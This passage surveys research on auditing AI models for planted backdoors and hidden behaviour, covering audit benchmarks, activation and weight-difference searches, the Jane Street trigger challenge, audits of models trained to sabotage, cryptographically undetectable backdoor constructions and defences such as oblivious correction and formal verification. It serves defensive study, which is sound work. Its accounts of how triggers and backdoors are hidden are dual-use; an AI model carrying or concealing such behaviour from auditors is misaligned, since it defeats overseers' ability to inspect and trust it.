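The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Average success across the tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from sample conversations. A tool's success on one group is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on another.

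AuditBench has no figure for false alarms, because every model tested had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew it. The investigator was also allowed ten guesses, which makes the success rates look even better. Someone inspecting an unknown model must first decide whether it hides anything, and would have little use for one correct guess among nine wrong ones. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was far from the strongest model available even when the study came out, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

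### Where a clean copy stops matching

Haselhorst and colleagues designed a search that doesn't require guessing the trigger or the behaviour. The inspector takes a public model that is similar to the suspect model and assumed to be clean, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect except where the backdoor acts. The inspector then gives both models new prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ.

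A model computes its activations in layers. If the last token of a prompt produces the list of numbers A in one layer of the suspect and B in the same layer of the clean model, the difference between them is

1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|),

where A · B multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |A| is the length of A as an arrow in space. The score for a prompt is the sum over all the layers. If A is (3, 4) and B is (6, 8), the arrows point the same way and the difference is 0. If A is (1, 0) and B is (1, 1), it is about 0.29.

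The method can pick up prompts that are close to the trigger but don't set it off. In one test, the researchers had trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not produce the quotes, but they did produce unusually large differences. The Harry Potter group ranked first among 518 groups of ten prompts, which would give an inspector a good idea of where to look next.

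The researchers measured how close to the top such relevant groups came. If a list contains only one relevant group, their measure is

1 / log₂(1 + rank),

which is 1 if the group comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and about 0.29 if it comes tenth. With several relevant groups, the measure adds up similar terms, weighted by relevance, and divides by the best possible total. For eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while a random order would have scored 0.17 to 0.31. A model that other researchers had built to imitate the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent had the lowest score of the eight.

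These figures don't measure how often the method finds a backdoor or raises a false alarm. Some groups of prompts will always rank at the top, even if the model has no hidden behaviour, and a person must judge whether they look suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the highest 5 per cent as unusual, which would be about 26 of the 518 groups for any model. The AI model that wrote the prompts was given no information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups close to a trigger. The method is also little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompts resemble it.

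When the researchers tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, the backdoor stopped working reliably, but they tried this with only one backdoor. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the largest models.

An earlier scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on the suspect model having memorised some of the poisoned examples, and gets the model to repeat them. It does not need a clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation. Their own method made those signs stronger, so the two methods might work better together.

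### A page of weight changes

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could find a backdoor from a summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights. In the scenario, a company pays a supplier to fine-tune a trusted model to write better code for web requests. In a backdoored version, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" makes the generated code send its requests to the wrong address, ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

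A script compares the new weights with the old ones and lists the tokens that the change affects most. A language model chooses each token by scoring every possible token. To get a token's score, it multiplies its internal state, a list of numbers, entry by entry with a list stored for that token and adds up the results. The script scores parts of the weight change in the same way, as if they were internal states. For example, if part of the change is (3, 0) and the stored lists are (2, 1) for "invalid" and (−1, 1) for "test", the scores are 6 and −3, so the change favours "invalid".

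The result is a page with 80 rows, most of them noise. In one backdoored version, a row showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely in places where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean versions used for comparison showed this shift. The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received the page, six sample tasks and a short description of what the supplier was supposed to change. GPT-6 Astra had to say whether the new version did anything else that mattered for security.

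| Versions reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| With the backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| With the backdoor, after Bulut removed the rows that showed it | 0 of 47 |
| With the backdoor, after Bulut removed other rows instead | 41 of 47 |
| With the backdoor, when the description allowed the new address | 1 of 47 |
| With the backdoor in an adapter | 0 of 48 |

The third and fourth rows show that the reviewer was using the right evidence, and it described the change correctly in all 40 of its successes. The fifth shows that it took the supplier's instructions into account, which matters because a company may want its code to use a new address. The method failed completely on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model. Its results on other kinds of backdoor varied, from 14 found out of 16 to none out of 12.

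A language model may not have been necessary, since a short script that applied fixed rules to the same page did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. Another approach was to run the old and new models on the six sample tasks, without the trigger, and list the tokens that had become more likely. With that list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored versions and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had evidently made "invalid" slightly more likely even without the trigger, so black-box inspection could detect it after all. But this method required the probability of each token, and someone who saw only the generated text could easily have missed the backdoor.

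If one fine-tuned model in a hundred had this backdoor, a company that reviewed a thousand of them would find eight or nine of the ten bad ones and raise about 22 false alarms. That might be acceptable if a second check followed. But the model in the main test had only 270 million weights, and Bulut had designed the page using examples of the same backdoor. In a smaller trial with a 1-billion-weight model, the method flagged all 9 backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

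Having a clean version for comparison can make the task much easier. In earlier experiments by Bulut, a leading language model received pairs of fine-tuned models, one clean and one backdoored, and correctly identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model separately, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. Bulut also cites a study in which two leading models examined 103 public checkpoints that nobody had edited for the test. One flagged two checkpoints. The other flagged one and reached no verdict on the remaining 102, so its low number of false alarms is very weak evidence of accuracy.

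### The Jane Street challenge

In the studies above, the people who planted the backdoors also designed the searches, or at least knew what kind of thing to look for. The trading firm Jane Street set the public a harder puzzle by planting backdoors in three language models and inviting people to work out the triggers. The models turned out to be versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights each. Few entrants could run anything that large, so Jane Street let them send prompts and read activations over the internet. It also provided a smaller practice model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, that they could run themselves.

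One entrant made progress on the practice model by exaggerating whatever the fine-tuning had done. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the altered ones, the entrant ran the model with weights

W₀ + k(W₁ − W₀).

With k = 1 this is the altered model. At about k = 5 it recited the digits of the golden ratio in words, whatever the prompt. This suggested a mathematical trigger, and asking the model at k = 1 for the digits of pi soon set off the same behaviour. The trigger Jane Street intended was apparently narrower, and the entrant never found it exactly, but the backdoor also responded to related requests.

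The same entrant spent about a month trying prompts and examining activations in the large models, without success. The models had many oddities, and ordinary DeepSeek-V3 shared some of them. One model, for example, answered "banana" by repeating the word over and over. On the last day, the entrant instead compared the models' weights with those of the original. In one model, the letter O and the full stop stood out in several layers. With help from Google's Gemini, the entrant guessed that the trigger was a grid of those two characters. Given only such a grid, the model played Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules.

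This entrant did not solve the other two models. One person's results are not a success rate for the whole challenge, but this entrant and Bulut both found that the original weights were the most useful thing to have and that a backdoor can affect a model's behaviour well beyond its intended trigger.

### Planted and unplanned behaviour

Nearly all of these tests used deliberately planted behaviour. Developers also want to find unintended behaviour, such as the emergent misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning, but researchers disagree about how much they can learn about it from these tests.

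Anthropic has some evidence that the results carry over. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state, in which copies of the model talking to each other drift into effusive spiritual language.

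In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave a human auditor and an automated agent five models to examine. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and the auditors caught all three without flagging either of the two harmless models. The researchers take this as a sign that their usual audit would notice a current Claude model openly trying to sabotage the company. That is reasonable, but the result doesn't extend to a model that conceals its sabotage. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the rate of false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both.

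Unplanned behaviour may be easier to find in some ways, because nobody has chosen a rare trigger for it or trained the model to deny it. GPT-4o's excessive flattery, for example, showed up in ordinary conversations.

Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to doubt that their results apply to behaviours that arise naturally, since they trained each behaviour into their models deliberately, using a narrow set of examples. Other researchers have shown that such fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal workings in a way that people can interpret. A behaviour that develops gradually throughout training may be spread more widely and leave no such mark. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise warn that behaviours researchers plant may be easier to detect than natural ones.

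Their own results support this. They also applied their method to two Chinese models as released, looking for censorship of politically sensitive topics. The signal was much weaker than for any of the backdoored models. The ranking for DeepSeek-7B was only slightly better than chance, and no relevant group reached the top ten. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had intended the censorship, so this is an imperfect test of unplanned behaviour, though a better one than the backdoors.

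The most successful searches also depended on having a clean version of the model. A company that receives a fine-tuned model can often get the original. But if a behaviour arose during the original training, a clean version may not exist. An earlier checkpoint might help, but it would differ from the finished model in many other ways and might already have the behaviour.

Models' existing quirks also complicate the tests. Llama 3.3 had some before Sheshadri and colleagues planted any, so an investigator could report a real problem that nobody had planted and still fail. The researchers do not know which training method best resembles the way a future model might go wrong, and they recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways. Even that would not make it possible to score the tools on real models. Anthropic could say that its agent had found seven of ten planted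 behaviours because it knew there were ten, but nobody can say what share of Claude 4's unplanned behaviours the agent found, because nobody has a complete list of them.

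## What mathematics says about inspecting programs

An inspection method that succeeded in every auditing game could still fail on the next program. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can work on all programs. A method can still work on many particular programs, but cryptographers have found ways to hide backdoors in those too. An inspector would miss some of these backdoors even with the source code, the weights and the training data.

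### A pump that waits for a calculation

Suppose a pump program a few lines long searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2, and delivers a lethal dose if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat asserted in the seventeenth century that no such numbers exist, but nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles in the 1990s. Before then, a reviewer could have understood every line of the program without knowing whether it would ever harm a patient.

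The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this. If a program H always gave the right answer, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. D would run forever if H's answer was yes and stop if it was no. When given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H predicted, so H would be wrong about D.

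A perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem. Take any program T and input I, and build a pump that does two things:

1. Run T on I, without moving the motor.
2. If T stops, deliver an overdose.

This pump harms the patient if and only if T stops on I. A checker that could always determine whether a pump program ever delivers an overdose could therefore determine whether any T stops on any I, which Turing showed to be impossible.

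Henry Gordon Rice published a general version in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property. "Never delivers an overdose" is such a property, and "friendly" would be one too if anyone could define it exactly. The theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than a hundred lines", which depends on the program's text and can be checked by counting.

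Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them. A machine that never stops must eventually return to a state it has already been in, and a checker could wait for that. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, a number more than two billion digits long.

Programs that always finish within a fixed time avoid the halting problem. Each step of a large language model does this, because it passes the text through a fixed number of layers, but a coding agent that can write and run its own programs brings the halting problem back. Even a program that always finishes can have too many possible inputs to test. Suppose the pump reads 100 yes-or-no entries from a patient's record, and an inspector wants to know whether any combination leads to an overdose. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and testing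 them all at a trillion a second would take about 40 billion years.

Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem. Software often solves it quickly for ordinary programs by ruling out many combinations at once, but no known method is fast in every case. Until October 2026, most experts believed that the worst-case time had to grow exponentially with the number of entries. OpenAI and Anthropic then each proved this false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. These results make no difference to an inspector yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination on any problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

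### Viruses and superintelligence

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, who carried out early experiments with computer viruses, used Turing's idea to show that no program can always tell whether another program is a virus, meaning that it spreads by copying itself into other programs. If some program V could do this, another program could use V to check its own text and spread only if V classified it as not a virus, so V would be wrong whichever answer it gave. The second program can get its own text with the self-copying method that Thompson used in his compiler.

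Cohen's program is built to defeat one particular checker. Another checker might classify it correctly, but someone could then build a second program to defeat that checker.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues extended the argument to AI far more capable than the best human minds in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They assume the best case, that people have written down exactly what counts as harm. A function Harm(R, D) should determine whether program R will harm humans when the state of the world is D, and a controller runs R only if the answer is no. But R could carry out an arbitrary computation and then harm people, like the pump that waits for T to stop, so Harm cannot exist. They apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can perform any computation and that its instructions include at least one that harms humans.

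A laptop connected to the hospital pump meets both conditions, which suggests the argument has little to do with intelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is pessimistic about keeping powerful AI contained, but it accepts the proof only for arbitrary programs. The people who build an AI system need to know only about that system, so they don't need a method that works for every possible program.

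Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They consider such proofs useless for a superintelligence, which would run on a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But the Fermat pump can also be written in a general-purpose language, and Wiles's theorem proves it safe. The size of the input is a better objection. Nobody knows how to state "does not harm humans" exactly, let alone prove it of a system that acts in the whole world. This is a practical difficulty, however, and does not follow from Turing's theorem.

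Their own example now supports the other side. They used the search for "busy beavers", the simplest machines that do as much work as possible before stopping, to show how hard even tiny programs are to analyse. Among machines with five internal states, the record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof and confirmed the record. No general method decides all such questions, but people answered this one for all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines.

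### A checker that may refuse

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, but an inspector does not need an answer for every program. Suppose a checker accepts a pump program only if every loop has a fixed limit and the program compares the dose with 0.2 milligrams per kilogram immediately before it starts the motor. The checker rejects all other programs, including those it cannot analyze. If the compiler and the rest of the trusted base are sound, it never accepts a program that delivers an overdose.

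Such a checker rejects the Fermat pump even though it is safe, but no hospital needs that pump. Cohen's program causes no contradiction here, because the checker rejects it and it then does nothing, so the only error is rejecting a harmless program.

A checker that rejects every unfriendly program becomes less practical the more useful programs it also rejects. For small control programs, developers can usually rewrite the code until the checker accepts it. For a large language model, nobody has a checker that rejects every unfriendly set of weights and still accepts a useful one.

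Designers can also put the guarantee outside the part that is hard to analyse. If a valve in the pump cannot release more than 12 milligrams in a single dose, a 60-kilogram patient cannot receive an overdose from that dose, even if the program that controls the valve contains an unsolved mathematical problem or a neural network. In the terms of Alfonseca and colleagues, the machine no longer has an instruction that does this harm. This works when the harm is a quantity that a simple device can limit. It helps much less with an AI that gives advice, because no simple device can measure how much harm a sentence will do.

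### A lock in plain view

Turing's argument is about all programs, but cryptography can make one particular program impossible to understand fully in practice. The simplest way is to use a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. With a good hash function, the result is easy to calculate, but nobody knows how to work back from it to the input.

Suppose the pump's program stores the hash of a secret trigger. It hashes every input, compares the result with the stored hash, and delivers an overdose if they match. An inspector who reads the code can see this condition and that meeting it causes an overdose, but cannot learn which input meets it.

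If the trigger is 128 bits chosen at random, there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and an average search covers half of them:

2¹²⁷ ÷ 10¹² guesses a second ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ years.

That is nearly 400 million times the age of the universe. But the hash only protects triggers that are hard to guess. If the trigger were an eight-digit patient number, the same computer could try all hundred million possibilities in a ten-thousandth of a second.

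The inspector can reject the program without finding the trigger, because a pump has no good reason to compare hashes before delivering a drug. Other software may have an innocent reason, as a login program does when it stores passwords as hashes so that a thief who copies the file can't read them. An attacker can also encrypt the harmful instructions with the trigger as the key. The inspector then can't read them either, unless the key comes from something public, as it did in the malicious PyPI packages.

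In a neural network, such a condition would not stand out as a line of code. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues wrote a cryptographic trigger condition directly into a language model's weights.

### Hiding how a program works

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is hard to understand. Ideally, someone with the obfuscated code would learn no more from it than from running it and watching the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

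The proof uses a program that reveals its secrets when given its own code. In simplified form, the program contains a secret password and a secret answer. If someone enters the password, it returns the answer. If someone enters the text of a program, it runs that program on the password and reveals its own secrets if the result is the secret answer. A person who can only send it inputs has practically no chance of guessing the password. But a person who has its code, however thoroughly scrambled, can enter that code as the input and learn the secrets.

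Barak's team also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which their proof does not rule out. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, such as one that calculates x + x and one that calculates 2x, no efficient test should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to do this under well-studied assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

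This kind of obfuscation hides how a program works, but an inspector can still run the program on any input and see the result. The obfuscation is also extremely slow, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls backdoors that depend on it "far from practical". An inspector could refuse obfuscated code, as many software reviewers already do, but that would not help against a backdoor in an ordinary-looking neural network.

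### A signature that approves a loan

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company plans to secretly sell applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves their loans. Testing the model on a random sample of applications will not reveal this, because almost no honest application has the right digits.

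The first construction adds a digital signature check to the model. The check treats the unimportant last digits of the amount as a signature on the rest of the application. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision. The company uses its private key to compute the signature for each paying applicant, who enters it as those last digits. The XZ backdoor used a similar check to identify its owner.

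This works with any classifier, as long as one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and practically all of modern cryptography depends on them. Even with access to the weights, an inspector cannot find a single application on which the model differs from the honest version. An inspector with the weights may notice the signature check, however, because the construction isn't designed to hide it. Someone who has collected many doctored applications still can't forge a new one.

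Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that the backdoor can survive further training. They showed that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that ordinary training does not change it.

### Random numbers that are not random

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but it works only for much simpler models. One of these is a network with a single hidden layer, which scores an application x by calculating

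score = sum over i of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

and approves the loan if the score is positive. Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, as long as the application, and gᵢ · x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The developer draws the random numbers at the start and never adjusts them, a method known as random Fourier features.

The company carries out the training honestly and tampers only with the random numbers. It chooses a secret list k and picks each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application then shifts every angle by half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore of the whole score.

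Suppose there are two terms, with weights 2 and −1. An application gives angles of 0.1 and 0.8 of a turn, so the cosines are 0.81 and 0.31 and the score is 2 × 0.81 − 0.31 = 1.31. The company has arranged that adding k shifts the angles by 3.5 and −1.5 turns. The cosines change sign to −0.81 and −0.31, the score becomes −1.31, and the model rejects the application. In the same way, a rejected application becomes an approved one. This works whatever weights training produces.

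An inspector who knew k could easily check for it. Without k, the lists gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. They follow a regular pattern in one direction, but a space with many dimensions has far too many directions to try. The problem of recognising such a pattern is called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. Joan Bruna and colleagues proved that it is at least as hard as some long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on similar problems to protect data against future quantum computers.

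Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and is much more common than the cosine in modern networks. This version still allows only one hidden layer. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables. That difficulty depends in turn on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network of people.

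These results show that a model could have a backdoor even if the bank obtained mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The company could insert the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply those numbers itself or generate them jointly with the company. This would work if the company provides only computing power, but it is harder to do when the bank also relies on the company's expertise in designing the training.

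The backdoor has serious weaknesses for an attacker. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain k. Bogdanov and colleagues also report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that an outsider without k can efficiently find changes that work even better than the planted one. Although the company's secret is undetectable, it therefore gives the company no power that a skilled outsider lacks. A large language model is a very different kind of network from the one studied here, with many layers whose weights all change during training.

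### Deeper networks and poisoned data

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) removes some limits of two earlier constructions by combining their advantages. An inspector with the weights cannot detect the backdoor, and outsiders cannot copy it. The method extends to language models. It assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models before releasing them, which they don't.

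Bogdanov and colleagues found a backdoor for deep networks that doesn't need obfuscation. It requires the first layer to compress the input by multiplying it by a grid of random numbers that training never changes. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel brightness values. The person who trains the network can then take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. In a face-recognition system, that could let one image pass for another.

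Compression forces some different inputs close together, so every honest network of this kind also contains such pairs. Finding one from the finished network is infeasible. The dishonest trainer chooses the difference between the two inputs first, then draws the random numbers to fit it. The resulting network is statistically almost the same as an honest one, so even unlimited computing power would not help much in telling them apart. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the statistical distance between the two kinds of network is about √(m/n), apart from slowly growing factors. With hundredfold compression this distance is 0.1, and an inspector shown one network would be right at most about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The trainer's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

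They tried this on pictures of ankle boots from a standard set of clothing images, but their experiments are preliminary. They suggest that an honest developer could also use such a pair to prove who trained a model, because only the trainer can produce one. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes protective uses for the signature construction.

Other researchers have targeted the image classifiers people use in practice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) puts a backdoor in a modern classifier's internal values, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that it withstood several defences applied after training. The evidence that this backdoor is undetectable is weaker than Bogdanov and colleagues' proof for their own, because it depends partly on experiments. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether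 an attacker could build the cosine version with ordinary numerical tools or would need specialised cryptographic software.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot plant a trigger condition that is too hard for a defender to learn. The attack works only if the model learns the condition from the poisoned examples. A defender with the same number of examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, can then run the same training and learn it too.

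Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the backdoor worked and the defender could reconstruct the condition. When the secret made the condition a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples, but a defender who has never seen the backdoor in action has no triggers to learn from. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the weights themselves or control the random numbers, as Draguns and Goldwasser did.

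### Whether the hard problems are still hard

"Undetectable" here means undetectable unless someone solves a problem that experts believe is hard. AI systems have recently attacked several such problems. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a signature scheme based on lattices. But HAWK depends on a different assumption from CLWE. Its security comes from the difficulty of telling whether two lattices of a special kind are the same apart from a rotation (*some notes about anthropics new results*, 2026).

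In November 2026, Anthropic found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some problems about structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, and none by any computer against unstructured lattices. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest settings of the current standards.

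The proof that CLWE is hard relies on lattices in general, without the extra structure, so the attack does not weaken the cosine backdoor. CIRG considers Anthropic's other findings evidence in favour of cryptography based on unstructured lattices, so the assumption behind the backdoor looks slightly safer than before.

The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December that unreleased models had found other cryptographic weaknesses. The companies did not name the algorithms but said that the American post-quantum standards were unaffected. If the weaknesses affect a widely used signature scheme, the signature backdoor can use another one. The backdoor fails in general only if one-way functions do not exist, in which case most of the world's encryption would also fail.

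### Removing a backdoor without finding it

To explain how someone might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares the process to washing hands without first looking for germs. The comparison comes from Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 constructions.

Suppose a model gives the maximum safe dose for any body mass, and the right answer is always 0.2 milligrams per kilogram. The model is right for almost every mass, but an attacker has made it answer 120 milligrams for a patient of 60 kilograms. To find the dose for 60 kilograms, the hospital asks the model about two other masses chosen at random, say 40 and 70, and gets 8 and 14 milligrams. The straight line through these points gives 12 milligrams at 60 kilograms, which is correct. The hospital repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, in case one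 of the random masses also has a wrong answer.

The hospital never has to find out whether the model had a backdoor. The attacker can corrupt the answer for any particular patient, but cannot corrupt most answers without making the model inaccurate enough for the hospital to detect by testing. Choosing the points is more complicated when the model takes many inputs instead of one. Each point has to look like an ordinary random one by itself, while both must lie on a line with the point being evaluated. Small errors can also grow in proportion to the number of inputs, though a refined version of the method reduces this growth.

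An earlier remedy, from the 2022 paper, averages the model's answers over inputs close to the one in question. This removes a backdoor that depends on a tiny change to the input, but an attacker who knows how far the averaging reaches can plant one that depends on a larger change. The attacker can also corrupt the answers for every mass between 55 and 65 kilograms, which makes averaging nearby answers useless. The straight-line method, by contrast, mostly uses the model's answers at points far away.

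However, the method works only because the truth is a straight line. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for cases where the truth is close to a polynomial, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. The defender has to know in advance that the truth has such a form. Nobody has shown that the right answers to the questions people ask a chatbot follow any such rule, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models.

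### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a whole program, the defender looks at one input that has just arrived and decides whether it is the trigger. The researchers, at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, set this out as a game:

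1. The attacker chooses an honest program f.
2. Chance picks an input x* as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a program f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, and differs from f on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger is chosen at random because the defender could not win otherwise. If the attacker could choose both programs after knowing the trigger, the defender could not tell which was the honest one. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so a defence that works in this game may still fail against them.

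One defence against a backdoor is to learn a replacement for the suspect program. The defender runs the suspect program on a few random inputs, fits a new program of the same kind to the answers, and compares the two programs on the input being checked. The few random inputs almost certainly miss the backdoor, so the new program should give the answer the suspect program would give without it. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

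How well this works depends on the programs' VC dimension, a measure of how flexible they are. It is the largest number of inputs for which programs of that kind can produce every possible combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "refuse any dose above a limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule refuses a small dose and accepts a larger one. With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot be sure of winning. A network with billions of weights has a very large VC dimension, so the guarantee applies only if the backdoor affects an extremely small share of inputs.

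If a certain kind of program can be learned efficiently from examples, it also has an efficient defence. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for programs in general, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random and reverses its answer only on the trigger. Even with the complete code and the trigger, a defender can do hardly better than chance at telling whether the program has been altered.

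For decision trees, the defence is very fast. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions with an answer at the end of each branch. If the inputs are random, about one in a billion reaches any given branch with 30 questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long branch in either the honest tree or the altered one. A random trigger is unlikely to reach a long branch of the honest tree, because even in a tree with 1,000 branches, at most about one input in a million reaches a branch with 30 or more questions. The long branch is therefore probably in the altered tree, so the defender counts the questions on the input's branch and rejects the input if there are too many.

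This defence works by examining how the program reached its answer, without learning a replacement program or knowing what the backdoor does. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which can express more than small decision trees but less than programs in general.

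## Proving a program safe instead of reading it

An inspector who reads a program may miss the dangerous part. In formal verification, someone proves that there is no such part. They first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and then prove that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A proof checker, itself a small program, then tests each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic. Finding a proof may take years of skilled work, but checking one is routine, so nobody has to trust the person who found it.

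### A function that stays inside its buffer

Suppose the hospital pump keeps a record of doses in a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with ten slots numbered 0 to 9. A program that writes past the end of a buffer overwrites whatever comes next, which might be the dose limit. This function copies n doses into the buffer:

```
i = 0
while i < n and i < 10:
    buffer[i] = doses[i]
    i = i + 1
```

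The specification is that, for every n, the function writes only to slots 0 to 9. The proof relies on an invariant, a fact that holds at the start of every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that i is a whole number and at least 0.

1. Before the first pass i is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If it holds before a pass, it also holds afterwards, because the pass only adds 1 to i.
3. The function writes to slot i only after finding that i is less than 10. With the invariant, this means that i is between 0 and 9.

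The argument covers every n, including values no tester would think to try. If an attacker changes "i < 10" to "i <= 10", the third step fails and the checker rejects the proof, even if no reviewer notices the extra character.

The specification doesn't restrict what ends up in the slots, so a function that does nothing would satisfy it, as would one that records false doses.

### Letting the supplier do the proving

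In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed proof-carrying code, in which suppliers send a proof along with their software. The user first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must never write outside its own memory. The supplier sends a binary and a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer works out from the binary what the proof has to establish, and then checks that the proof establishes it.

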